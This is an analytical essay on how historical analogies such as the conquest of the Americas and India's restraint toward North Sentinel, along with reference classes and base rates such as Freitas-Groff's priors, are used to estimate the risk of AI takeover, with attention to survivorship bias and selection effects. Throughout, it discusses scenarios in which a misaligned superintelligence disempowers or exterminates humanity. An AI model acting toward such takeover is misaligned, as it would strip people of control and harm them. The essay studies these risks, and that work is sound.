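# Reference classes and survivorship bias in historical analogies for AI risk

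## What people infer about AI from encounters between strong and weak peoples

Historical analogies for AI risk use the fate of weaker human groups, after stronger ones reached them, to judge how people would fare alongside advanced artificial intelligence. The AI is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Such a system would be misaligned if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Humanity has never shared the planet with a superintelligence, so writers turn to human history. Some cite conquests, while others cite small peoples whom a powerful neighbour left alone. Their conclusions depend on which cases they pick and on which peoples lasted long enough to leave a record.

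Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people should compare the dawn of misaligned superintelligence to Europeans colonising the Americas, according to a paraphrase in the New York Sun. Europeans arrived with ships, steel and firearms that the inhabitants lacked, and with diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Over the following centuries they took most of the land of two continents. In the analogy, AI takes the place of the Europeans and everyone now alive takes the place of the inhabitants, which implies a grim future for humanity.

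Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values) have taken comfort from India's treatment of the people of North Sentinel, an island about ten kilometres wide in the Bay of Bengal. The islanders hunt with bows and spears and refuse almost all contact, although a city of more than 100,000 people is two hours away by boat. In 2018 they shot dead an American missionary who had landed illegally. Indian officials watch from a distance and keep outsiders five kilometres from the shore, a policy that Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* describes as "eyes on, hands off". The islanders have nothing that India needs, live on land that others could use, and kill trespassers, yet India lets them live as they choose. A superintelligence with suitable values might treat humanity the same way.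 Others reply that a truly benevolent power would want a better life for the islanders than the one they have, so even people who accept the comparison disagree about how comforting it is.

### The argument, premise by premise

The warning and the reassurance have the same structure:

1. In past encounters between a strong and a weak people, the weaker party usually fared in a certain way.
2. Humans facing advanced AI would be the weaker party in a relevantly similar encounter.
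3. So humans should expect to fare in that way.

A strong–weak encounter is sustained contact between two human groups, one of which starts with much greater military, technical or organisational power. The capability gap is the difference in power between them, whatever measure one uses.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, so historical evidence could show it to be false. Testing it means asking how the writers who rely on it picked their cases, whether famous conquerors such as Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque were typical, whether the count leaves out peoples that vanished, and what a fairly drawn list of encounters would look like. It also means defining "fared". A people can die out, survive under foreign rule, or keep its customs but lose its land, and the same case can count as a good or a bad ending depending on whether one tracks survival, self-rule, customs or land.

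North Sentinel Island, the standard reassuring case, resembles an AI takeover as Paul Christiano defines it. Christiano, an alignment researcher who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, gives his definition in the lectures printed in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The Sentinelese are roughly that powerless against India. They run their own island, but India enforces the exclusion zone around it, and they could not compel India to maintain it. Applied to AI, the case is therefore a takeover that leaves survivors. Christiano regards even that as the end of human sovereignty and something to work very hard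 to avoid.

Premise 2 is a claim about likeness, which history alone cannot establish. Writers often assert it in a sentence. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, for example, places a superintelligence in "the Norman position relative to humanity", after the medieval conquerors who took lasting control of larger and older societies from a small base. But the likeness has to include whatever caused the outcome. A wide capability gap was one cause, perhaps the main one. The conquerors were also human beings who wanted land, labour and converts, however, and no conquered people had designed and trained its conquerors. Whether those differences matter determines how much evidence even a carefully chosen class of human encounters can provide about AI.

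The argument's conclusion also depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. A base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. If 70 of 100 peoples in a class lost their independence, the base rate is 70 per cent, and the argument applies that figure to humanity. But any event belongs to many classes. The arrival of advanced AI might be a meeting between unequal parties, but it is also the introduction of a new technology, a class with a different base rate of disaster. Nothing about the event itself determines which class to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. Christiano goes further and denies that any reference class can show whether a takeover is a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent event. He still puts the chance at something like 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast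 and as easily as they can, but he regards any such figure as subjective opinion.

### Existence, frequency and mechanism

A historical case can support three kinds of claims. A biased selection of cases does the most harm to claims about how often something happens and the least to claims about what is possible.

North Sentinel supports the claim that a state with overwhelming force can decline, for decades, to take over a small people that has nothing to offer it. This is an existence claim, a claim that something can happen, so one sound case is enough, even if somebody went looking for it. A poor description of the case can still undo the claim. India sent contact missions to the island for years. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in them between 1986 and 2004, now doubts that the isolation can last, and Arab News reports that poachers and would-be internet celebrities keep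 entering the closed waters. Officials count the islanders from a distance, so nobody knows whether they are increasing or dying out. The 2001 census recorded 39 people and the 2011 census 15, while the current official estimate is 50. The case is good evidence that a strong state can restrain itself, but much weaker evidence that the islanders are doing well.

A frequency claim holds that something usually or rarely happens, such as "weaker peoples are usually destroyed" or "strong states usually leave harmless peoples alone". The choice of cases is critical to supporting such a claim. The cruder error is selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. If a writer picks ten encounters because they were conquests, those ten can't show how often encounters end in conquest. Survivorship bias is harder to notice. It arises when cases that ended in disappearance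 are less likely to be in the sample, whether or not the writer intends this.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker people disappeared in 60 of 100 encounters, and that nine in ten of the surviving peoples left a usable record but only three in ten of the vanished ones did. A historian who gathered every usable record would have 36 survivals and 18 disappearances, and would estimate the rate of disappearance at one third instead of the true 60 per cent. Reading more in the same archives would not correct the error. The historian needs a sampling frame, which is a list of all the cases that could be selected, compiled without regard to how they ended.

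A mechanism claim holds that a certain cause produced an outcome and would do so again under stated conditions. Disease is the obvious example. Survival International, a rights group cited by Arab News, says diseases brought in by outsiders had a "devastating impact" on other Andaman islanders, and that the neighbouring Great Andamanese declined by as much as 99 per cent. The evidence for a mechanism comes largely from the details of the case, such as who fell ill, when, and after contact with whom. If a historian has traced that sequence, it is still evidence even if somebody picked the case for its shock value.

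The first problem is the claim "would do so again". To learn when contact leads to collapse, a researcher also needs cases in which the population survived contact, and a collection of collapses contains none. Missing cases can also hide a cause. Suppose that, of the 60 vanished peoples in the invented hundred, war destroyed 18, who appear in records because armies write dispatches, and epidemics destroyed the other 42 before anyone arrived who could write about them. The historian would conclude that war was the danger and miss the epidemics.

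To be relevant to AI, a historical mechanism must also be able to operate between machines and people. Software cannot infect people with smallpox, so deaths from imported disease add little to Shlegeris's warning, however many there were, unless someone argues that AI could cause harm in a similar way. Evidence about how strong parties treat people who hold something they want could add much more.

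The popular argument depends on premise 1, and the word "usually" makes that premise a frequency claim, the kind that biased selection damages most. The argument would avoid this problem if it were weakened to "stronger arrivals have sometimes dispossessed the people they found, so a stronger AI might do the same." But neither side would be satisfied with that version, because a disaster that might happen could have a probability of 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

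### From alien contact to AI

People compared contact with extraterrestrials to the conquest of the Americas before they applied the comparison to AI. In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking said in a Discovery Channel series that a visit from aliens would probably go much as Columbus's landing had, which "didn’t turn out very well for the Native Americans", as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010). Time's *Cryptids* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking aliens warning* reported the remark in nearly the same words. Hawking suggested that the visitors might have used up their home planet's resources and become nomads, looking for worlds to conquer and colonise. Columbus, however, was looking for a western route to Asia, and Europe had not exhausted its resources. Hawking took the outcome from the historical case but not the cause, so it is unclear how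 much his prediction relied on the history.

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) had already attacked the picture of history behind such remarks. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, asked whether alien civilisations and humanity's possible "posthuman" descendants would spread across the galaxy, which he called the empire-state model, or stay compact and perfect their use of the resources at home, the city-state model. Most of his case for the city-state does not depend on history. He argues that expansion served biological drives to reproduce and to fill every niche, and that a civilisation of uploaded minds or robots would have shed those drives. Conquest is also expensive, and in his judgement it cost Spain and Portugal more than it brought in. If he is right about motives, premise 2 is doubtful, because a strong party without the conquerors' drives differs from them in a relevant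 way. An obvious reply is that an agent can want more energy and materials without any urge to breed, since most goals are easier to reach with more of both.

He argues briefly from history that colonial expansion "has been an exception, rather than the rule". He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the contemporary United States, against countless city-states in ancient Greece, pre-Aryan India, medieval Italy, Mayan Mexico and elsewhere. He warns that because large states dominate the present, "observation-selection effects" can make empires look typical when they are not. These effects are distortions that arise because the observer's own situation determines which cases come into view. The same paper gives an example from astronomy. A wasteful civilisation leaks light and radio waves into space and an efficient one does not, so the first aliens that astronomers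 detected would probably be more wasteful than most.

This is sound as a caution, but the evidence is thin. Ćirković gives no list to support his count. His categories overlap, since Athens was a city-state and, as he mentions elsewhere in the paper, also the head of an empire. Counting people ruled instead of states might reverse the result. Premise 1 also requires the share of weak peoples who fared badly once an empire had reached them, whereas he gives the share of states that became empires. He ranks the historical argument as his weakest, and adds that the opposite conclusions people draw from history are weak for the same reason.

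He describes a bias that makes people overestimate how often strong societies set out to conquer. Survivorship bias would have the opposite effect. If vanished peoples are missing from the record, people underestimate how badly the encounters that did happen turned out for the weak. Both errors could occur at once, because the first is about how often strong societies attempted conquest and the second is about how encounters ended.

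Hawking and Shlegeris at least agree that humanity is in the position of the people on shore watching the ships arrive. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2026) instead compares AI to the newly found continent and the public to Europeans around 1500, who had to rely on reports from adventurers with every incentive to exaggerate. He sorts the reports by how much they claim. People who expect AI to matter about as much as the internet resemble those who thought Columbus had found some profitable islands. Those who expect another Industrial Revolution resemble anyone who guessed at whole continents and future empires. Utopians and prophets of doom resemble Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth.

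This version has no conqueror and no weaker party, so premise 2 drops out and the question becomes how far to trust the explorers. Douthat says the middle reading proved correct for the Americas, but he adds that nobody could have been sure of that in 1500, that it need not be correct for AI, and that AI is moving much faster. Still, two writers have now drawn incompatible comparisons from the same few decades of history, and nothing in the events decides between them; each writer assigned the roles before drawing the lesson. Douthat allows that some of the decisions that followed the discovery were morally disastrous, but his judgement that it changed the world "without changing the fundamentals of human existence" fits the Europeans who were waiting for news far better than it fits the people Columbus met.

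## The reference-class problem and the base rates it yields for AI

Shlegeris and Douthat took different lessons from the same voyages because they put AI in different classes of event. Philosophers of probability encountered the problem of choosing a reference class long before people worried about AI, even in cases as simple as drawing a ball from an urn.

### One event, many classes

The frequency interpretation defines a probability as the share of cases in an endless sequence that have some attribute, such as the share of red balls in endless draws from an urn. A single draw has no frequency, so the logician John Venn and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach assigned a single event to a class of similar events and gave it the frequency of that class.

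Wesley Salmon illustrates this problem in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) with two urns. The left one holds only red balls, and the right one holds red, white and blue balls in equal numbers. If the next draw is from the right urn, it belongs to the class of all draws from that urn, a third of which are red. But it may also belong to a sequence that alternates between the urns, in which two thirds of the draws are red. The probability of red is therefore a third or two thirds, depending on the class. The argument about AI has a further difficulty, because it is also unclear what counts as faring badly, whereas the attribute in Salmon's example is simply red.

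Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon points out that narrowness and reliability conflict. The members of a narrower class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the statistics are less reliable. Reichenbach knew that his advice did not yield a single answer. He held that talk of one event's probability was a convenient fiction and that practical needs often decide the choice of class.

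Salmon proposed narrowing a class only where doing so changes the frequency of the attribute being predicted. To estimate the chance that a forty-two-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer will live another ten years, one should consider his age, sex, occupation and health. Sorting such men further by eye colour or licence plate shrinks the sample without changing the frequency of survival. A property is statistically relevant if the attribute's frequency among class members with that property differs from its frequency in the whole class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant property remains to divide it by. Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class to which the event belongs.

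Under this rule, a property may divide a class only if a person can apply it without using the outcome. "Every third draw" qualifies, but "every draw of a red ball" does not, because it selects on the outcome.

Even so, the rule can give two answers, as Salmon concedes. Suppose that red comes up in a quarter of prime-numbered draws and three quarters of even-numbered draws, and that no further division changes either frequency. The second draw is both prime and even, and the rule provides no reason to prefer one frequency over the other.

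Salmon thought theories that treat probability as a person's degree of belief had no special problem with single events, because people can hold beliefs about single events directly. But Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem returns in every account of probability informative enough to guide action. Someone can give a 20 per cent chance of disaster without naming a reference class, but must then explain why anyone should act on the number. Christiano must do the same for his 50 per cent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's result and concludes that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain people's degrees of belief.

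According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the reference-class problem small across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. These tools therefore help an insurer, who makes thousands of predictions at once, more than someone making a single prediction about the arrival of superintelligence.

### Why the narrowest class for AI is empty

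The narrowest class for AI is the arrival of a superintelligence. It has no past members, so its base rate is undefined rather than zero. Broader classes have more examples, but those examples are less like AI. The arrival of a species far more intelligent than its neighbours has perhaps one clear example, humankind. Encounters between unequal human groups are much more numerous, but both parties were always human. Inventions are more numerous still, but almost none could act on their own.

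Salmon's rule does not justify the estimate. He allows for two kinds of ignorance about whether a class is homogeneous. Sometimes nobody knows which property would divide it, as when doctors cannot tell why penicillin cures some infections and not others. Sometimes people know the property, but sorting the cases by it would take too much work, as with the exact starting conditions of every coin toss. Neither applies to AI. The property that might matter is being more capable than humans, and past cases are easy to sort by it because none of them has it. The historical record therefore cannot show whether that property changes the rate of disaster.

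A forecaster can respond by giving up on classes, or by trying several imperfect ones and seeing where the estimates fall.

### Six classes and their results

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects six reference classes to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might loosely belong. He used them to find priors, the probabilities to start from before weighing arguments specific to AI. His priors for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimated the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would control, which ranges from 5 to 60 per cent.

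His fifty-year estimates, with weighted arithmetic means, are as follows.

| Reference class | Extinction, lowest to highest | Extinction, mean | Share of resources, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 30.5% |
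| Product defects | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | no estimate | 20% |
| Average across classes | | 3.75% | 15.7% |

The high extinction figures come from newly capable species. Freitas-Groff starts with the megafauna, the large animals that died out in great numbers soon after humans reached them. By the count he uses, half of the species and 67 per cent of the genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared. Because humans may not be typical of intelligent newcomers, he also averages the human figure across other apes and monkeys, which have driven nothing to extinction as far as he knows. Dividing 50 per cent by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. He also includes invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species'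 chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it. The estimate can thus change 450-fold depending on which animals count as intelligent newcomers, so the reference-class problem recurs within a single class.

He also has to guess how fast AI would act, because the megafauna extinctions he counts took place over about 36,000 years. If AI acted at a biological pace, fifty years would bring almost no extinctions, so he rounds the human-based figures to zero. If impact depends on the amount of computation, he estimates that AI could match the whole human record of extinctions in fifty years. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

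Humans appear to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff treats the contrast as a loose analogy for worries about AI that becomes powerful very quickly. The class is also not homogeneous in Salmon's sense, because the extinction rate varies with how suddenly humans arrived. Anyone who applies the megafauna figure to AI therefore needs a view on how suddenly AI will arrive.

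The lowest figures come from known threats such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attack. The highest of them, 0.056 per cent, rests on the assumption that deaths from bioterrorism follow a power law, a distribution in which enormous events are rare but possible. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the danger from AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and a system with goals might do it deliberately. He also notes a selection effect, which is a form of survivorship bias. If an asteroid had exterminated humanity, nobody would be alive to study it, so long-standing natural hazards may look safer than they are. He thinks this effect matters less for recent, man-made threats.

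Inventions need a formula, because no invention has yet exterminated humanity and the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if he had already observed half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2).

The answer depends on n, the number of inventions we count as ones a sensible person might once have feared. His percentages imply about seven such inventions for a risk of 6 per cent and about eighty for a risk of 0.6 per cent. He also calculates an upper bound. If every invention carried a risk p, the chance of surviving all n of them would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1 per cent when p is about 48 per cent for seven inventions, or between 5 and 6 per cent for eighty. But a list of past inventions has the same defect as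 the record of asteroids, because no living person could compile one that included a human extinction.

Freitas-Groff has little confidence in the other two extinction classes. The 58.5 per cent figure for product defects is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and a recall is very different from an extinction. For AI systems to date, he fitted curves to a database of AI incidents that contained very few deaths, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

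He gives the most weight to newly capable species and the next most to known threats. The means of these two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the result depends heavily on the method of averaging, which is a matter of statistical judgement. The arithmetic mean across all the extinction classes is 3.75 per cent, more than a hundred times the geometric mean, which he takes over odds, of 0.032 per cent. Suppose there were just two estimates, 50 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is about 25 per cent. As odds they are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9,999, and the geometric mean of those is about 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while very low ones pull down the geometric mean.

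He does not explain the ceiling of 1 in 6. The extinction estimates closest to it all come from the species class. One of them, 16.8 per cent, comes from dividing the 67 per cent loss of genera among four genera of great ape. He thinks only the megafauna support a probability of extinction in the middle or upper double digits. He suggests that humans may be an anomaly among capable species, or that, as the most capable species so far, they may be the best available guide to something even more capable.

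The classes rank differently for control of resources. Newly capable species give the lowest mean, partly because Freitas-Groff again divides the human share among the apes and other primates. AI systems give the highest, because he extrapolates from consultants' and bankers' forecasts of automation. He was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction. However, the figures measure different things. Machines can do half the work in an economy without deciding how it runs. For inventions, he uses the probability that an invention transforms society instead of a share of resources. The arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake. The mean for AI systems, 30.5 per cent, is lower than the lowest estimate he reports for that class, 34.3 per cent, which is impossible for a weighted mean. Correcting it would raise the 15.7 per cent average.

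Encounters between human groups are not among the six classes. While compiling the figures on governments and corporations, Freitas-Groff considered adding data on the disappearance of indigenous peoples, such as a projection that 90 per cent of minority languages will die out. He decided against it because much of what such data measure is absorption or assimilation, which he did not regard as comparable to extinction. That is a fair reason to leave the data out of the extinction estimates, but not out of the estimates of control, because a people whose descendants survive but whose land belongs to someone else has lost control of its resources. The exercise therefore supplies no base rate for Shlegeris's comparison, although one of the two outcomes it covers, loss of control, is well suited to it.

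### Whether such exercises help

Forecasters call this approach the outside view. They set aside the details of a case and look at how similar cases turned out. Its best-known success is against the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. People usually make better estimates when they check how long similar projects took. Freitas-Groff appeals to this research and to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

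Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, objected that people use the outside view to end conversations. One person declares that AI belongs to a particular reference class. When another points out how AI differs from the rest of the class, the first replies that base rates are known to beat intuition, so the difference can be ignored. Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should begin the discussion, and encourages readers to adjust his numbers based on other arguments.

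A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference class tennis". *The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 blog post, describes a version in which the two sides keep arguing over whether some example belongs in the class. In the case of AI, one side might cite the extinction of the megafauna and the other the history of inventions.

Freitas-Groff grants the point but does not consider it a fatal objection. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a spread of estimates can still indicate a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. This is useful because someone who puts extinction at 60 per cent from past cases alone is relying on the megafauna, and an opponent can dispute that comparison.

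The claim about a reasonable range is weaker. The range covers the classes that one person thought of, and he says he has probably omitted some. There is no complete list of reference classes to sample from. A seventh class could widen the range, and several near-copies of an existing class could shift the average unless somebody noticed the duplication. He did give less weight to estimates that largely repeated one another, but he used his own judgement to do so. His range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 shows how much the available analogies disagree. It would limit what a reasonable person could believe only if AI were known to resemble at least one of them.

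Sceptics deny this. Their best argument is that the studies in which base rates beat intuition took the new case from the same population as the old ones. A person estimating when they will finish this year's Christmas shopping can look at previous years, and a firm's next project is much like its last. On a strict test, a new case belongs in a class only if it resembles the members about as much as they resemble one another. Asteroids, car recalls and giant ground sloths are too different from one another to form such a class, and a superintelligence would differ from all of them in ways nobody has observed. Comparing them with AI is therefore only an analogy, which may suggest things worth investigating but isn't supported by the track record of forecasting from base rates. On this view, a figure such as 3.75 per cent is worse than no figure, because policymakers may mistake its precision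 for knowledge.

The test is hard to apply consistently, because even next year's shopping differs from last year's and somebody has to judge that the difference is minor. That judgement is far harder for AI, where no feedback will correct a mistake before the event.

Some forecasters want people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using instead. They complain that the phrase now covers trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction, which lends the credibility of a tested method to others with no track record. Other forecasters see little need for a ban, because speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and would settle for "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Either change would improve the debate over historical analogies, where a writer who mentions Cortés may be estimating a frequency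 or only illustrating a point.

*The Outside View isn’t magic* recommends settling disputes over reference classes by finding out why the outcomes occurred. Its example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a government rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching better. People who understand this can assess a new case by asking whether those being measured have the means and the motive to distort the measure, instead of arguing about whether the case belongs with schools or with Soviet shoe factories. They can also identify exceptions. A central bank can use national output to guide its policy because no single factory gains anything by falsifying its tiny contribution.

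For encounters between peoples, this means replacing a claim about how often strong parties dispossessed weak ones with a claim about why they did. If historians knew which conditions led to dispossession, people could ask whether those conditions hold for AI and worry less about how to label the class. But nobody has a model of AI behaviour as well tested as Goodhart's law, so the advice is a goal and does not yet settle the argument.

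### Exempting AI from every class

Critics of AI-risk arguments complain that if AI is too different to fit any reference class, no evidence can count against the claim that it is dangerous. Whenever someone cites a reassuring base rate, a defender can answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome whatever obstacle stopped disaster in the past. Because nobody has specified that system in detail, defenders can say it differs from earlier cases in whatever way their argument requires. Evidence from present-day AI cannot refute the claim either, since the claim is about future AI. The critics suspect this is why people who share the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 1 per cent and 50 per cent. They add that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine, made without any archive, deserve even less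 trust.

A published reply accepts part of this. It argues that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a bad guide to whether AI will automate all human mental work. Electricity, television and the internet did not, but there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. On whether powerful AI would strip humanity of control, the reply argues that there is no good alternative to conceptual argument, and it recommends humility because such argument can go badly wrong in both directions.

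The critics are right to reject a bare claim that AI is different. Their case is weaker when someone states a difference in advance and it has consequences people can check. For example, developers can already copy a trained AI system quickly and cheaply, whereas no conqueror could copy an army. Researchers can therefore study how copies behave together without waiting for superintelligence.

A writer who dismisses the record of past inventions because AI is unlike anything before it must also reject the conquest of the Americas as a source of base rates. Cortés's conquest may still illustrate how a small force can overturn a large state, but it can no longer serve as evidence of how often the weaker party loses.

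## How each side picks its cases

People who cite Cortés or the Sentinelese seldom explain why they chose those cases over others. But many say what they want the case to prove, which is usually enough to work out how they chose it.

### The warnings

The essay that compares a superintelligence to the Normans lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong, and pairs each with precedents in which its author thinks a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. His stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence match failures that keep recurring in the real world. He therefore selects cases partly by outcome, because an encounter that ended without serious harm would not qualify.

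The first of the thirteen groups concerns power asymmetry. Eight of its fourteen entries describe one people or state gaining power over another.

| Encounter | Advantage the author stresses | Where his account ends |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in Australia | Technology and organisation, against small and dispersed communities | Settlers take the land and devastate the population |
| Cortés and the Aztecs | Timing, terror, and alliances with discontented subject peoples | The empire falls |
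| Pizarro and the Incas | Capture of the emperor during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population | The chain of command collapses |
| Portugal in Africa, Asia and Brazil | Ships, cannon and navigation | Local rulers grant monopolies and concessions |
| Normans in England, southern Italy and Sicily | Heavy cavalry, castles and a reliable supply of trained warriors | Native elites lose most of their power |
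| European states in Africa | Superior technology | Europeans divide the continent among themselves |
| Manchus and Ming China | Alliance with a Ming general after rebels took Beijing | A new dynasty rules |
| East India Company in India | Military victories, alliances and the right to tax | The Company governs much of the subcontinent |

The weaker party does not hold out in any of the eight entries. The other six cover invasive animals on islands, the Stuxnet worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, the Bolshevik seizure of power, Bismarck's unification of Germany, Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal, and a group of six rulers from Alexander the Great to Lee Kuan Yew. Two of those rulers were stopped, Napoleon by a coalition and Caesar by assassins. The author sees this as a sign of how much effort it takes to stop such people.

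The selection rule would have produced zero out of eight whatever history was like, so the result is less damning than it sounds. A list compiled in some other way would include Ethiopia, which the entry on the partition of Africa leaves out. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent while European states took most of the rest of the continent.

The author also seems to use the outcome to decide which side was stronger. By his own description, Ming China was much larger and richer than its conquerors, and the Normans conquered societies that were richer and more populous than their own. Anyone who had compared population and revenue beforehand would have called the Ming the strong party. If the Ming had repelled the Manchus, nobody would now list the episode as a weak people resisting a strong one. Salmon's rule forbids using the outcome this way, because people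 must be able to sort cases without knowing how they ended.

Cortés and Pizarro come up so often that one essay, AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, is only about them and a Portuguese contemporary. But some prominent pessimists make little use of conquest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says he often uses the example of squirrels and humans. Squirrels don't know about guns or traps, so they couldn't describe how people might kill them all, and he thinks humans are equally unable to say how a superintelligence would kill us. An online critic nevertheless credits the conquest analogy to him.

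On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy argues that a group of humans can control any one person because all humans have roughly the same power and intelligence, but a superintelligence might be a million times smarter. That would count against using human history at all, since the Spaniards and the Aztecs would be near equals in the respect that matters most, and no conquest comes close to the gap he has in mind. His example of squirrels facing humans is an odd choice for a warning, however, because people could kill many more squirrels than they do. The example shows how little the weaker party understands, but leaves open what the stronger party will want.

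Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a conquest as an analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence to attack with technology that people did not know was possible, and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. They describe such surprises as "what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technological capabilities meet," in a passage quoted by the reviewer Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* The word "usually" makes this a claim about how often the weaker side is surprised, which is different from how often it is destroyed. The Aztec example alone doesn't show how common such surprises are, so testing the claim would require a list of encounters, including some in which the weaker side already knew about the other side's weapons, perhaps through trade.

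### The reassurances

The economist Garett Jones draws his cases from the present instead of the past. According to *AGI & War*, a reply to his Twitter posts, he suggested that some parties today are already vastly more powerful than others, and that this is evidence against superintelligence leading to doom. *AGI & War* calls the argument reasonable and explains that powerful countries generally find it better to trade with weak ones than to destroy them and take what they have. The United States could perhaps defeat Mexico, but most of the value in Mexico's economy comes from its people, who are hard to control by force, and a war would destroy much of what they produce. The reply then disputes whether this would still be true once machines could do the work, an objection about AI rather than the choice of cases.

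Jones's sample is an extreme case of survivorship bias because it covers only the present. It can include many weak parties that trade with strong ones, but none that a strong neighbour destroyed.

The argument from the Sentinelese depends on a single case. One proponent credits the islanders' survival to modern society's respect for their autonomy, and thinks an aligned AI might show humanity the same respect. He concedes that outsiders once had a very different attitude, which people now condemn as colonialist.

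Given that concession, North Sentinel is a reassuring example only if the period when the islanders' isolation was respected is a better guide than the period before it. The example also depends on which island is chosen. If India's contact missions had ended in settlement, nobody would cite North Sentinel as an example of restraint. Some neighbouring peoples would be poor examples to use instead, because their numbers collapsed after contact.

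Another participant in these discussions notes that AI is often compared to the Spanish conquerors, but that most "civilised" peoples have apparently given up practices such as confiscating land in Algeria, and have condemned colonialism. He asks whether an AI that shared their ethics would therefore be unlikely to disempower humanity, and whether such ethics are stable.

His second question is a good one, because values that moved away from conquest within a few generations could presumably move back. His first question also depends on the AI sharing those values, which people who worry about misalignment doubt. Even if modern ethics had ended conquest for good, that would reassure only someone who already expected developers to succeed in passing those ethics on to the AI.

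### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call the underlying mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the researcher wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates the problem with seven countries, where A and B grew quickly and C, D, E, F and G grew slowly. A researcher who studies only A and B can find what they have in common, but also needs to know whether the slow-growing countries share it.

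Her main example is the claim that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown fast while their governments tightly controlled labour. Several concluded that this control had contributed to the growth, for example by appealing to foreign investors.

Geddes tested the idea on a wider set of countries. She scored labour repression in each from 1 (free unions and fairly common strikes) to 4 (unions that were illegal or completely controlled by the government, no strikes, or severe violence against workers). She compared these scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth, and repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth rates. She then included developing countries from every region, leaving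 out communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. In this larger group, more repression went with slightly slower growth, and repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation.

The specialists behind the East Asian sample studied the region they knew and had not looked for fast growers. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in this period, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region was nearly the same as choosing for fast growth. Someone writing about AI who knows the history of Mexico and Peru can make the same error, ending up with cases of conquest without looking for them.

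Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory. Other factors might be hiding a real effect, and some versions of the theory apply only to countries at a certain stage of industrial development. When she limited the test to countries at least as advanced as South Korea, a straight-line fit to repression explained just 1 per cent of the variation. A curve in which moderate repression helped and extreme repression did not was still possible, but it depended heavily on Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and it weakened when she included a few more countries.

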